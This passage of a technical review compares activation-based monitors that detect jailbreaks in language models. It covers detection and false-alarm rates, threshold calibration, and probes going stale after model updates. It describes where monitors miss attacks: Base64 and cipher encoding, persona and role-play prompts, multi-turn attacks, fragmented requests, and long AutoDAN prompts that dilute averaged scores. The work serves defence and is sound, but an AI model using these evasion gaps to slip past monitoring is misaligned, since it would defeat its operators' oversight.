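| SALO | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDAN | 10% on XSTest | 98.8%, 98.8%, 100% |
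| Linear probe | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Optimised suffix | 10% on XSTest | 82.9%, 71.0%, 64.2% |
| Linear probe | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Forced opening | 10% on XSTest | 96.5%, 68.1%, 87.3% |
| Linear probe | Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDAN | 10% on XSTest | 99.2%, 32.0%, 98.8% |
| Refusal projection, last token | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Forced opening | 10% on XSTest | 42.3%, 16.9% |
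| Refusal projection, last token | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | AutoDAN | 10% on XSTest | 61.2%, 18.0% |
| RTV | Llama-3-8B | Reworded requests | About 5% of calibration prompts | 58% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Public jailbreaks | 0.7% on ordinary short prompts | 97.6% |
| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Multi-turn attacks | 11.5% on harmless multi-turn security conversations | 73.8% |
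| Google DeepMind's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks in very long prompts | 1.2% on very long harmless prompts | 97.0% |
| Anthropic's probe | Claude Sonnet 4 | Human attempts to get weapons information | 0.1% on WildChat | Not given; attack success rate about 1.4% |
| Accumulated entropy, aligned | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Average over seven types | 4.4% on XSTest and OKTest | 77.3% |
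| Attention entropy | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Average over seven types | 5.1% on XSTest and OKTest | 75.1% |
| Next-word entropy | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Average over seven types | At most 5% in training | 16.0% |
| Tensor factors | Eight models | Mostly role-play | Not given | Not given |

### Three open models at one threshold

The rows for SALO, the linear probe and the refusal projection are the easiest to compare because Hu and colleagues tested all three on the same attacks and set their thresholds by the same rule. SALO, which looks for strong local patterns across layers and tokens, flagged at least 85% of every attack type without training on any of them. The linear probe sometimes matched SALO but sometimes failed badly. Hu and colleagues write that SALO's advantage on optimised suffixes in Mistral is up to 75%, but the results they report differ by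 only 25.5 percentage points.

The probe failed on AutoDAN in Mistral even though its AUROC on the ordinary test, XSTest, was 0.970 for that model, the highest of its three results and better than SALO's 0.932. A monitor can therefore separate XSTest's harmful prompts from its harmless ones and still miss a harmful request when a jailbreak surrounds it.

Optimised suffixes were the hardest of the three attacks for SALO to detect in every model. In Llama, SALO flagged 98.3% of plain harmful requests but only 85.4% of requests with a suffix. Part of this drop probably comes from SALO's final layer, which also takes in responses from the suffix.

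Optimised suffixes are the easiest attack for a text-only filter to detect. Hu and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a passage is according to a language model. It flagged every optimised suffix in all three models, because the suffixes are gibberish. But it flagged no AutoDAN prompts in Mistral, and at most 1.5% of plain harmful requests in any model. Running such a filter beside an activation monitor would catch the attack that SALO detects least well, at least while suffixes look like gibberish.

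### Why averaging misses AutoDAN

When Hu and colleagues replaced the strongest response with the average in Llama, detection of AutoDAN fell from 100% to zero, and setting a new threshold did not help. Detection fell only to 75.4% for optimised suffixes and to 96.4% for forced openings. AutoDAN detection probably fell further because an AutoDAN prompt adds much more text to the request than a suffix or a forced opening does, and averaging over that text dilutes the response.

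Suppose a filter outputs 6 at three positions in a harmful request and 0.5 everywhere else, and the alarm threshold is 1. For a request of 12 tokens, the average is 1.88. Adding a suffix of 20 tokens lowers the average to 1.02, which still raises the alarm. If the prompt has 400 tokens in total, the average is 0.54, barely above the 0.5 of a harmless prompt. The maximum is 6 in all three cases.

An average can also be too high if the text around the harmful request scores high. The averaged refusal projection flagged every jailbreak but only 31.7% of plain harmful requests in Llama and 25.8% in Qwen, so it must have been responding to something in the jailbreaks other than the harmful request.

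Taking the maximum seems to matter more than the shape of SALO's filters. A simplified version, whose filters covered one layer and one token at a time, still flagged 98% of AutoDAN prompts and 80% of optimised suffixes. It did slightly better than the full version on plain requests and forced openings. Using filters that span neighbouring layers and tokens therefore added about five percentage points on suffixes and little elsewhere. Moving the window in Llama from layers 5–15 to layers 3–12 had a similar effect, lowering detection to 79.8% for suffixes and 90.8% for AutoDAN.

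### The probes for Gemini and Claude

Kramár and colleagues applied publicly known jailbreaks to harmful requests about cyberattacks to make 17,108 test prompts. The probe they selected missed 2.4% of these, compared with 8.6% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks made the requests easier for the probe to catch. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a text classifier, missed almost the same share of requests with jailbreaks as without.

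One possible reason is length, because the selected probe keeps the highest windowed average and a longer prompt has more windows. But the plain attention probe doesn't take a maximum, and it also missed a smaller share of jailbreaks (2.4%) than of plain requests (10.0%). It seems more likely that well-known jailbreaks contain wording that the probes associate with attacks. Harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks would have tested this, but the test data included none. The simplest probe, which averages all tokens, missed a larger share of jailbreaks (70.5%) than of plain requests (13.7%).

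Multi-turn attacks were harder to detect. The selected probe missed 26.3% of them, and Flash missed 13.5%. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, which may partly explain why the probe missed so many. A linear probe with a moving average missed 5.4%, but it also flagged 75.4% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it was mostly detecting the topic of security. In very long prompts, the selected probe missed 3.0% of attacks.

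Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The threshold was set so that the probe refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, so the probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse, and the probe and the Haiku classifier together did much better than either alone.

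This attack success rate is a share of all attempts, including those that would have failed even without the probe, so the probe may have missed a larger share of the harmful replies. If half of the attempts drew a harmful reply, the probe missed 2.8% of those replies, and if only a tenth did, it missed 14%. Cunningham and colleagues also counted an attack as stopped if the probe raised an alarm at any point in the reply, even after some harmful content had appeared. They acknowledge that this may make the rate too low.

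### Signals from attention and uncertainty

The six signals that Dang and colleagues compared do not measure harm or refusal directly. Three of the four that matter most here come from attention entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. If the model gives each of *K* tokens a share *pᵢ* of its attention, the normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

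The value is 1 when the model attends equally to every token and 0 when it attends to only one. With four tokens and attention shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the value is 0.68.

Dang and colleagues gave each of three models 650 jailbreak prompts from seven families and 550 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They recorded the signals before the first word of the reply and over the next tokens, for up to 32 readings. They set the thresholds on part of the harmless data, aiming for at most 5% false positives, and measured detection on the rest.

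The paper's own signal compares recent attention entropy with the entropy measured over the prompt, then accumulates the differences as the reply proceeds. The original version raised the alarm at high values and caught almost no attacks. After the signal's direction was aligned with the data, it caught 77.3%, the best result of the six. The signal therefore carried information about jailbreaks, but mostly with the opposite sign to the one expected.

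Plain attention entropy caught 75.1% of attacks by the end of the observation period, so the extra processing had gained very little by then. It did make detection faster. The aligned signal had caught 41.8% of attacks before the first word of the reply and 64.9% by the fourth reading, compared with 36.0% and 45.5% for attention entropy. But false alarms from the aligned signal tended to last longer.

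Another version, which recentres the deviation on its own recent average, caught 43.6%. The remaining signals caught far fewer: 16.0% for the entropy of the next-word probabilities, 14.8% for a related measure of low confidence, and 2.4% for the absolute size of the deviation. A model's next-word probabilities are apparently not much more spread out than usual when it answers a jailbreak.

How well attention entropy separates harmful requests from harmless ones depends heavily on the choice of harmless data. When Dang and colleagues compared harmful requests with school mathematics problems, many layers had an AUROC close to 1. With ordinary harmless instructions instead, many layers were near 0.5 and some fell below it. The near-perfect scores therefore reflect the difference between mathematics problems and instructions more than the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

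### Comparing different false positive rates

The monitors in the table can't be meaningfully ranked by the share of attacks they flag, because their false positive rates differ. The same monitor can look good or bad depending on its false positive rate. For example, if a monitor's scores for harmless inputs follow a bell curve, and its scores for attacks follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations, it detects 76% of attacks at a false positive rate of 10%, 37% at 1%, and 14% at 0.1%.

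False positive rates also depend on which harmless prompts are used to measure them. At a single threshold, the selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, 6.7% of harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks, and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. XSTest consists of deliberately misleading prompts, so SALO would probably flag far fewer than 10% of ordinary requests. Hu and colleagues expect the rate in real use to be negligible, but they didn't measure it. XSTest is also too small to support a threshold as strict as Anthropic's, because one false alarm among its 250 harmless prompts is already a rate of 0.4%.

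A 10% false-positive rate might be tolerable in the first stage of a cascade. If SALO blocked replies by itself, it would need to be tested at a much lower rate, and its published results don't show how many attacks it would catch at that rate.

Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. At equal false positive rates, SALO beat the linear probe on optimised suffixes in all three models, and both beat the refusal projection at the last token on every attack. Across studies, only broad patterns are reliable. A monitor that keeps the strongest signal detects known jailbreaks fairly easily when they contain a clearly worded request. Requests that are reworded or unfold gradually are harder to detect, as RTV's 58% on reworded requests and the Gemini results on multi-turn attacks suggest.

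### Encoded requests

A monitor that looks for signs of harm or refusal depends on the model recognising the harm. An attacker can encode a harmful request, for example in Base64, which turns "hello" into "aGVsbG8=". If the model can't read the encoded request, its activations represent little more than a string of odd characters, so a harm probe has nothing to detect. Hu and colleagues list this as a limitation of SALO but don't measure it. They suggest decoding such text first or adding a separate filter.

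A model that can't decode a request usually can't answer it, so little harm results if the monitor misses it. The dangerous case is when a model understands a request well enough to answer it, but its activations don't represent the request as harmful when the monitor reads them. Dang and colleagues found that undefended Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B blocked 60% to 90% of the optimised suffixes but none of the cipher prompts. These figures come from another language model's judgment of the replies, so they don't show what the activations represented. The closest direct evidence is that the requests disguised as code had low harmfulness and refusal readings when Chua and colleagues tested Llama.

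A monitor can still catch encoded requests by their unusual form, as RTV did with Base64, but it could also flag harmless encoded text. The recentred entropy signal also rose quickly on cipher prompts in all three of Dang's models. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

A monitor that misses an attack in the prompt may still catch it in the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found that when attackers scattered fragments of a request through a longer text, the attack often became detectable once the model began to respond, because the model reassembled the fragments.

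### Role-play and personas

Persona jailbreaks were very effective in the Assistant Axis research, but there is little evidence about how often a monitor would catch them.

Dang and colleagues tested AIM, a well-known prompt that tells the model to play an amoral character. Attention entropy detected many of these prompts early in Qwen and Gemma, but the paper shows this only as curves, and the table averages AIM with six other attack types. Without a defence, Qwen2.5 blocked 92% of the AIM prompts and Gemma-2 only 6%, so most of the prompts caught in Qwen would have failed anyway.

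The tensor factors of Kadali and Papalexakis come from data made up mostly of role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules. They stack the activations of all prompts into a three-dimensional block and approximate it as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

$$X_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{kr}$$

Here *n* is the prompt, *t* the token position and *k* the entry of the activation. The classifier uses only the 20 values of *a* for each prompt, which give the strength of each pattern in it. Kadali and Papalexakis describe the results as consistently high across eight models, starting from early layers, but they present them as curves of F1, a score that combines the detection rate with precision. Like precision, F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are. A monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has an F1 of 0.90 when half of the prompts are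 attacks, and about 0.02 when one in a thousand is.

The classifier probably detects what jailbreak prompts look like, rather than a loss of refusal or of the Assistant character. It worked on base models, which have had no safety training, and on a version of Llama modified not to refuse. Such models have little or no refusal signal for a jailbreak to weaken. Detecting the look of jailbreak prompts would be useful against familiar jailbreaks, but it gives less reason to expect the classifier to catch new ones.

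The study's most prominent figure, 78%, is the share of 100 jailbreaks that failed when the software skipped layers with suspicious activations, so it is not a detection rate. Most of the 22 that still worked relied on a persona or role-play. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that such prompts repeat their instructions so often that some of the instructions' influence survives.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as part of a story, the selected Gemini probe missed 42.5% of them and Flash missed 20.7%. This test falls between static and adaptive attacks, because Gemini rewrote each request in a single attempt but an automated search had improved its instructions. The result may not apply to personas, since a story doesn't have to assign the model a character.

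None of these studies gives a detection rate for persona jailbreaks alone at a stated false positive rate. They also don't test the projection on the Assistant Axis as a detector, although it measures the change that a persona jailbreak is meant to produce.

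## When does a good test score fail to carry over to use?

A monitor can do well in tests and badly in use even when no attacker knows it exists. The test may have measured how well the monitor recognises harmful requests, but the operator needs to stop successful jailbreaks. The test prompts may have come from the same collections as the training data, or the developer may have updated the language model since the test. AUROC doesn't reveal some of these failures because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and a monitor in use needs one to decide when to raise an alarm.

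### Harmful intent and jailbreak success

Developers usually train monitors on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. That label describes the request, but a jailbreak's success also depends on the model's reply. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a score that identifies harmful requests also predicts which jailbreaks will work.

The monitor's main score comes from attention instead of the residual stream. The monitor inserts a short learned sequence at a fixed place before the user's message and measures how much attention the prompt's last token gives it. A classifier trained on harmful and harmless prompts turns the measurements from 20 attention heads into a score. Because the sequence comes before the user's message, the measurement point doesn't move when a jailbreak lengthens the prompt. The model then answers the original prompt, without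 the inserted sequence.

Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and wrote each one both plainly and inside a jailbreak template. They spread five templates, such as a role-play and a research pretext, evenly over both groups so that the template couldn't indicate whether a goal was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B answered the prompts, and Llama Guard 3 classified its replies as harmful or not.

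| | Plain | In a template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that drew a harmful reply | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| AUROC for telling harmful requests from harmless ones | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The templates made the requests more dangerous but lowered their harm scores. The result in the last row is worse for an operator, because a randomly chosen successful template attack has a higher harm score than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time. The figure for plain requests points the same way but is based on just five successes.

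A selection effect could explain much of this. If a model refuses partly because it represents a request as harmful, it will tend to answer requests that produce a weak harmfulness signal, and a score built on that signal will be lowest for those requests. Luo and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, though they don't claim to have established the cause. They suggest that a template weakens the features the score is based on and separately changes whatever governs compliance.

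The reversal also occurs without the inserted sequence. Reading attention without inserting anything gave an AUROC for success of 0.149, and an adaptation of HiddenDetect, which looks for refusal words in intermediate layers, gave 0.248. Differences between the templates explain part of the reversal, since the templates that worked best also tended to have the lowest scores. When Luo and colleagues compared each score with the average for its own template, the AUROC rose to 0.333, still well below chance.

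In other models, with scores computed from each model's own attention, the AUROC was 0.078 for Qwen2.5-7B, where only ten attacks succeeded, and 0.470 for Mistral-7B. Mistral had already answered 68 of the 100 plain harmful requests. If the selection explanation is right, selection should have little effect in a model that seldom refuses, and the AUROC should be near chance, as it was for Mistral.

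On Llama, the AUROC also varied with the type of attack. It was about 0.2 for optimised suffixes and AutoDAN, but 0.48 for two other methods. A second judge, Qwen3, labelled only 14 of the 27 successes in the main test as successes, but the AUROC under its labels was again 0.220.

### What a filter would stop

Luo and colleagues set a threshold on harmless prompts, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%, and measured 5.7% on harmless prompts they had held back. At that threshold the filter stops 31 of the 73 failed template attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. The harmful share of what gets through therefore rises from 27% to

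$$\frac{27-4}{100-(31+4)} = \frac{23}{65} \approx 35\%$$

On a test that labels prompts by intent, this filter would have a detection rate of 35%, because it blocks 35 of 100 harmful requests. But it prevents only 4 of 27 harmful replies, or 15%. The model would not have answered the other 31 blocked requests harmfully even without the filter.

A looser threshold, with a measured false positive rate of 11.1%, stops 59 attacks that would have failed anyway and 8 that would have succeeded. Of the 33 attacks it lets through, 19 (58%) produce harmful replies.

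The filter reduces the number of harmful replies from 27 to 23 and then to 19, even though the percentages rise. Blocking 5.7% of all prompts at random would stop about 1.5 of the 27 successful attacks. The drop from 27 to 23 is about 2.6 times as large, for the same burden on harmless users. The percentages also depend on the test set containing only harmful requests. Luo and colleagues compared the harmful share after filtering with the share after blocking equally many prompts at random. At the stricter threshold the difference was 8.4 percentage points, and it shrank to 0.7 when they added an equal number of harmless requests.

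Whether the intent label is suitable depends on the monitor's job. An operator who wants to find accounts that keep attempting misuse should also count failed attempts, and a harm score suits that purpose. If the goal is to block harmful replies, the operator needs to know how many successful attacks the monitor catches, and measuring that requires real replies from the monitored model.

### Training on outcomes instead

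The internal measurements did contain information about whether an attack succeeded. Luo and colleagues used the same attention measurements to train a classifier on whether the reply was harmful, and it had an AUROC of 0.930 on template attacks. They kept all versions of a goal in either the training data or the test data. When the classifier blocked as many attempts as the harm score did, 6.2% of the attempts that got through were harmful, about 4 of 65, compared with 23 of 65 for the harm score.

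The advantage shrinks on less uniform data. When Luo and colleagues left one template out of the training data and tested on it, the method's AUROC was 0.875. On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, a more varied collection of adversarial prompts, its AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words of the prompt.

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) gives a stronger reason for caution, because its probes were less accurate on attack methods left out of their training data. The study applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the last token's activation to predict which attacks would succeed. When the training data included every attack type, accuracy was above 80% in three of five models and at least 70% in the other two. The study then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training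 in turn and tested the probes on it. Accuracy on the unseen method was often worse than guessing, and the average was mostly under 70%. Only probes on the Mistral model, which had little safety training, did consistently better.

Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so the model doesn't explain the difference, but the kinds of attack probably do. Luo and colleagues used five templates, all short instructions wrapped around the same goals, while Kirch and colleagues used methods ranging from replacing letters with numbers to filling the prompt with example dialogues. An outcome-trained probe can apparently recognise success in a new template that resembles the old ones, but not reliably in a new kind of attack, which is the case operators would most like it to cover.

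Labels that record whether an attack succeeded also apply only to the model that was attacked. Luo and colleagues sampled five replies per prompt from Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and counted an attack as successful if any of the five was harmful. The outcome differed among the three models for 81% of the goals, compared with the 29% that random variation between replies would produce. A developer would therefore have to collect new labels for each model. A monitor that reads the reply as well as the request, as Anthropic's does, partly avoids the problem because it can score the harmful text as it appears.

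### Testing on the training sources

Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie* that ordinary tests overstate the AUROC of safety detectors by 0.080 to 0.165, a result that Luo and colleagues cite. Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Some datasets contained ordinary requests or emails, and others contained harmful requests, jailbreaks, or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads.

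Fomin trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the user's message and tested them in two ways. The usual method splits the pooled data at random, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. The stricter method trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

| Model | AUROC, random split | AUROC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
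| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The rounded scores imply a gap of 16.9 points for the smallest model, slightly more than the 16.5 that Fomin gives.

The random split is too easy because a dataset's style can reveal the label. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. If every email in the training data is harmless, a probe can score well by recognising emails. Fomin trained another classifier on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time.

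A probe tested on the same kind of text it was trained on can raise many more false alarms when it is used on other text. The Enron dataset contains only harmless business emails, so any email a probe flags is a false alarm. A probe for Llama that had trained on some of these emails flagged 0.8% of the rest, but it flagged 17.4% when Fomin left the Enron emails out of training.

The losses were uneven. On another dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Probes for Llama detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections they hadn't been trained on, while probes for Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. It is therefore hard to predict from a good average how a probe will do on a particular new source.

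Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including giving some training examples more weight and removing the directions that best identified the datasets. None raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the datasets lowered it by 1.75 points, though accuracy rose 21.4 points on one dataset and fell 34.4 on another. These directions apparently overlap with those that distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, so removing them also removes information the monitor uses to detect attacks.

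Some of the gap may arise because the stricter AUROC pools scores from many separately trained probes, and a score of 2 may mean different things on different probes. Fomin reports that the best threshold varies widely between them. These differences in scale would lower the pooled AUROC even if each probe ranked prompts well, but an operator who has to choose a threshold in advance would face the same difficulty.

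This inflation affects some published results less than others. Hu and colleagues removed known jailbreaks from SALO's training data, so its jailbreak detection rates measure performance on unfamiliar attacks.

A test can also reveal the label through formatting. Luo and colleagues encoded harmful prompts in Base64 and two simple ciphers but left the harmless prompts in plain English, and the monitor reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.89. A simple measure of how random the characters were, which needs no language model, reached at least 0.997 on the same task. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the monitor's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, about chance. RTV's result on Base64 prompts still needs to be checked against harmless prompts encoded the same way.

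### Choosing a threshold from too little data

A monitor can rank new prompts fairly well and still have a badly placed threshold. Luo and colleagues' harm score had an AUROC of 0.850 on WildJailbreak. They had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but on WildJailbreak it flagged 0.2% of the harmless prompts and only 3% of the harmful ones. A threshold chosen for WildJailbreak would have caught 25% of the harmful prompts.

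Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many harmless examples an operator needs. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless examples and wants to be 95% sure that the false positive rate is at most *α*. The threshold is too low only if all *m* examples fall below the level that a share *α* of harmless inputs exceeds. The probability of that is (1 − *α*)*ᵐ*, so the operator needs

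$$(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 5%, a test needs at least 59 harmless examples and no false alarms. A limit of 1% needs 299 examples, and a limit of 0.05%, the share of real traffic that Anthropic's system flagged, needs 5,990. The 250 harmless prompts in XSTest are too few for even the 1% limit. The examples must also be independent and come from the same population as the live traffic.

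When a monitor's threshold is set from a small sample of harmless examples, it has to be cautious, so the monitor detects less. In one of Gao's tests, a monitor for high-stakes requests combined activations with features of the text and had an AUROC of 0.957. With only 69 harmless examples and a 5% limit on false positives, the threshold had to be the highest score among those examples. The monitor then flagged 0.7% of the harmless test inputs and 64% of the high-stakes ones. It would have caught more high-stakes requests with a threshold that used the full 5%, but 69 examples were too few to justify one.

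More calibration data doesn't help if the live inputs differ from the calibration inputs. Gao also tested whether activations could predict that an AI agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10% produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. If the calibration and test tasks had come from the same population, a rate of at least 18.7% would have occurred about twice in a thousand tries. A monitor that used only the visible text also reached 20.0%, so the failure wasn't specific to activations. A different way of combining the activations had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but with false alarms limited to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction. The test was slightly smaller than planned, which makes the exact rates uncertain.

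The rate also depends on what the operator counts. A monitor that checks a conversation at every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a false positive rate of 5% and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 40\%$$

An operator can't predict how many conversations a monitor will interrupt from its false positive rate on single messages alone. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and the errors always occur together in the same conversations, the chance of a false alarm in a harmless conversation is also 5%. If the errors are spread across more conversations, the chance is higher.

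### Which updates make a monitor stale

A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, but operators often change the model afterwards. For example, they may quantise it (store its numbers less precisely to save memory) or fine-tune it (train it further). Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, changed the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the original probes on the changed models' activations.

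The four monitoring tasks were detecting harmful prompts, high-stakes prompts, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. With six layers and five versions of each probe, there were 2,520 comparisons. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share losing at least 0.05 | Share ending below 0.70 |
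|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the model | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation left nearly all the probes intact, while fine-tuning damaged almost half of them. Merging the weights added by fine-tuning into the model made no difference, so the damage comes from the training rather than from how the operator runs the result. Unlike fine-tuning, quantisation is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and it seems to largely preserve the activations too.

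Across all the updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes prompts and 8% for requests the model should refuse. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probes read. The low share for requests the model should refuse is encouraging for jailbreak monitors, although that test used direct requests from XSTest, not jailbreaks.

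When a probe fails after a model update, the new activations usually still contain the information it needs. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 of the comparisons, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the probe reads the first. Before the update, harmful prompts average (2, 0) and harmless ones average (0, 0). After it, harmful prompts average (1, 2) and harmless ones average (1, 0). The old probe's reading now averages 1 for both groups, so it can't separate them, but a new probe that reads the second number would separate them as well as the old one did before the update.

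The refusal direction and the Assistant Axis don't need a trained classifier, but both are fixed directions computed from one version of a model. Fine-tuning could make them out of date in the same way, though Duan tested only trained probes.

### When AUROC holds and the threshold fails

An update can also shift all the scores together without changing their ranking. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful prompts follow bell curves with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of harmless prompts. An update then adds the same amount to every score.

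| Change in every score | False positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.92 |
| +1.3 | 15% | 83% | 0.92 |
| −1.3 | 0.01% | 5% | 0.92 |

AUROC can't change here, because the difference between any two scores stays the same. But in one case the monitor raises 15 times as many false alarms as the operator chose, and in the other it misses nearly every attack.

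Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found both problems in public models. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a later version. Replacing the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 with its chat version raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% and the detection rate from 40% to 79%, while AUROC moved only from 0.917 to 0.911. Replacing the v0.1 chat version with v0.2 lowered the detection rate of a probe built for v0.1 from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

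Shire and Kim ran 18 such tests in two groups of nine. In the first group, where most updates turned a base model into a chat model, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight tests. In the second, where most updates changed a model already trained for chat, the rate doubled in two tests and fell by more than half in one. They also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. The later training steps of two open models, OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, changed the rate by less than a quarter.

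No AUROC in these 18 tests changed by more than 0.006, far less than the typical loss under LoRA in Duan's study. Shire and Kim do not explain the difference, but the probes may be part of the reason. Duan read only the last token, while Shire and Kim averaged over many tokens and chose settings that kept the probe's weights small. Averaging and small weights could each make a probe less sensitive to small changes.

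Some of the false alarms were on requests that merely sound dangerous. At one layer of Mistral, switching from the base model to the chat version raised the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the probe flagged from 5% to 48%.

Safety training can have a similar effect. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B v0.1 separately on general instructions and on safety data, for 25 steps each. In the worst layer, the false positive rate was 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact ratio could change with another run.

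An operator can detect most of these failures without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and counting how many cross the old threshold. Shire and Kim tried this on 156 combinations of update and layer, looking for cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved. This method caught 94% of those cases and wrongly flagged 11% of the rest, while a check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught 2% of them.

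If all the scores drop together, the monitor catches fewer harmful prompts, and fewer harmless prompts cross the threshold. A fall in the number of harmless prompts flagged is therefore a warning sign, but measuring detection itself requires labelled harmful prompts.

### Repair without new labels

The simplest fix is to choose a new threshold. Shire and Kim did this by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model in their first group and using the scores to set the threshold. The average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but detection did not always return to its earlier level. One probe's detection rate had risen from 40% to 79% with the update to Mistral's chat version, and the new threshold lowered it to 35%. The stored prompts also have to resemble current traffic, for the reasons Gao's agent test shows.

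Setting a new threshold can't help a probe that no longer ranks prompts well. For those cases, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map *A* that turns the new activations back into the old ones. The unchanged probe *h* then reads the mapped activation:

$$\text{score} = h\big(A\,x_{\text{new}}\big)$$

In the two-number example, the map would turn the second number back into the first. Of 216 comparisons in Duan's repair experiment, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the actual recovery was nearly complete. Probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Results were much worse when Duan fitted the map to mismatched pairs of activations, so the improvement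 depended on correct pairing.

A map that restores the ranking doesn't necessarily make the old threshold work again. Shire and Kim fitted two kinds of map to 27 updated models or test conditions and kept the old threshold. With ridge regression, the false positive rate differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, that happened in 13. An operator who uses such a map should therefore measure the false positive rate again and probably choose a new threshold.

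Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid most of the dependence on a model's own coordinates. They choose several hundred example prompts as anchors and describe each new activation by its angle to every anchor's activation:

$$r_k(x) = \arccos\!\left(\frac{x \cdot a_k}{\lVert x \rVert\,\lVert a_k \rVert}\right)$$

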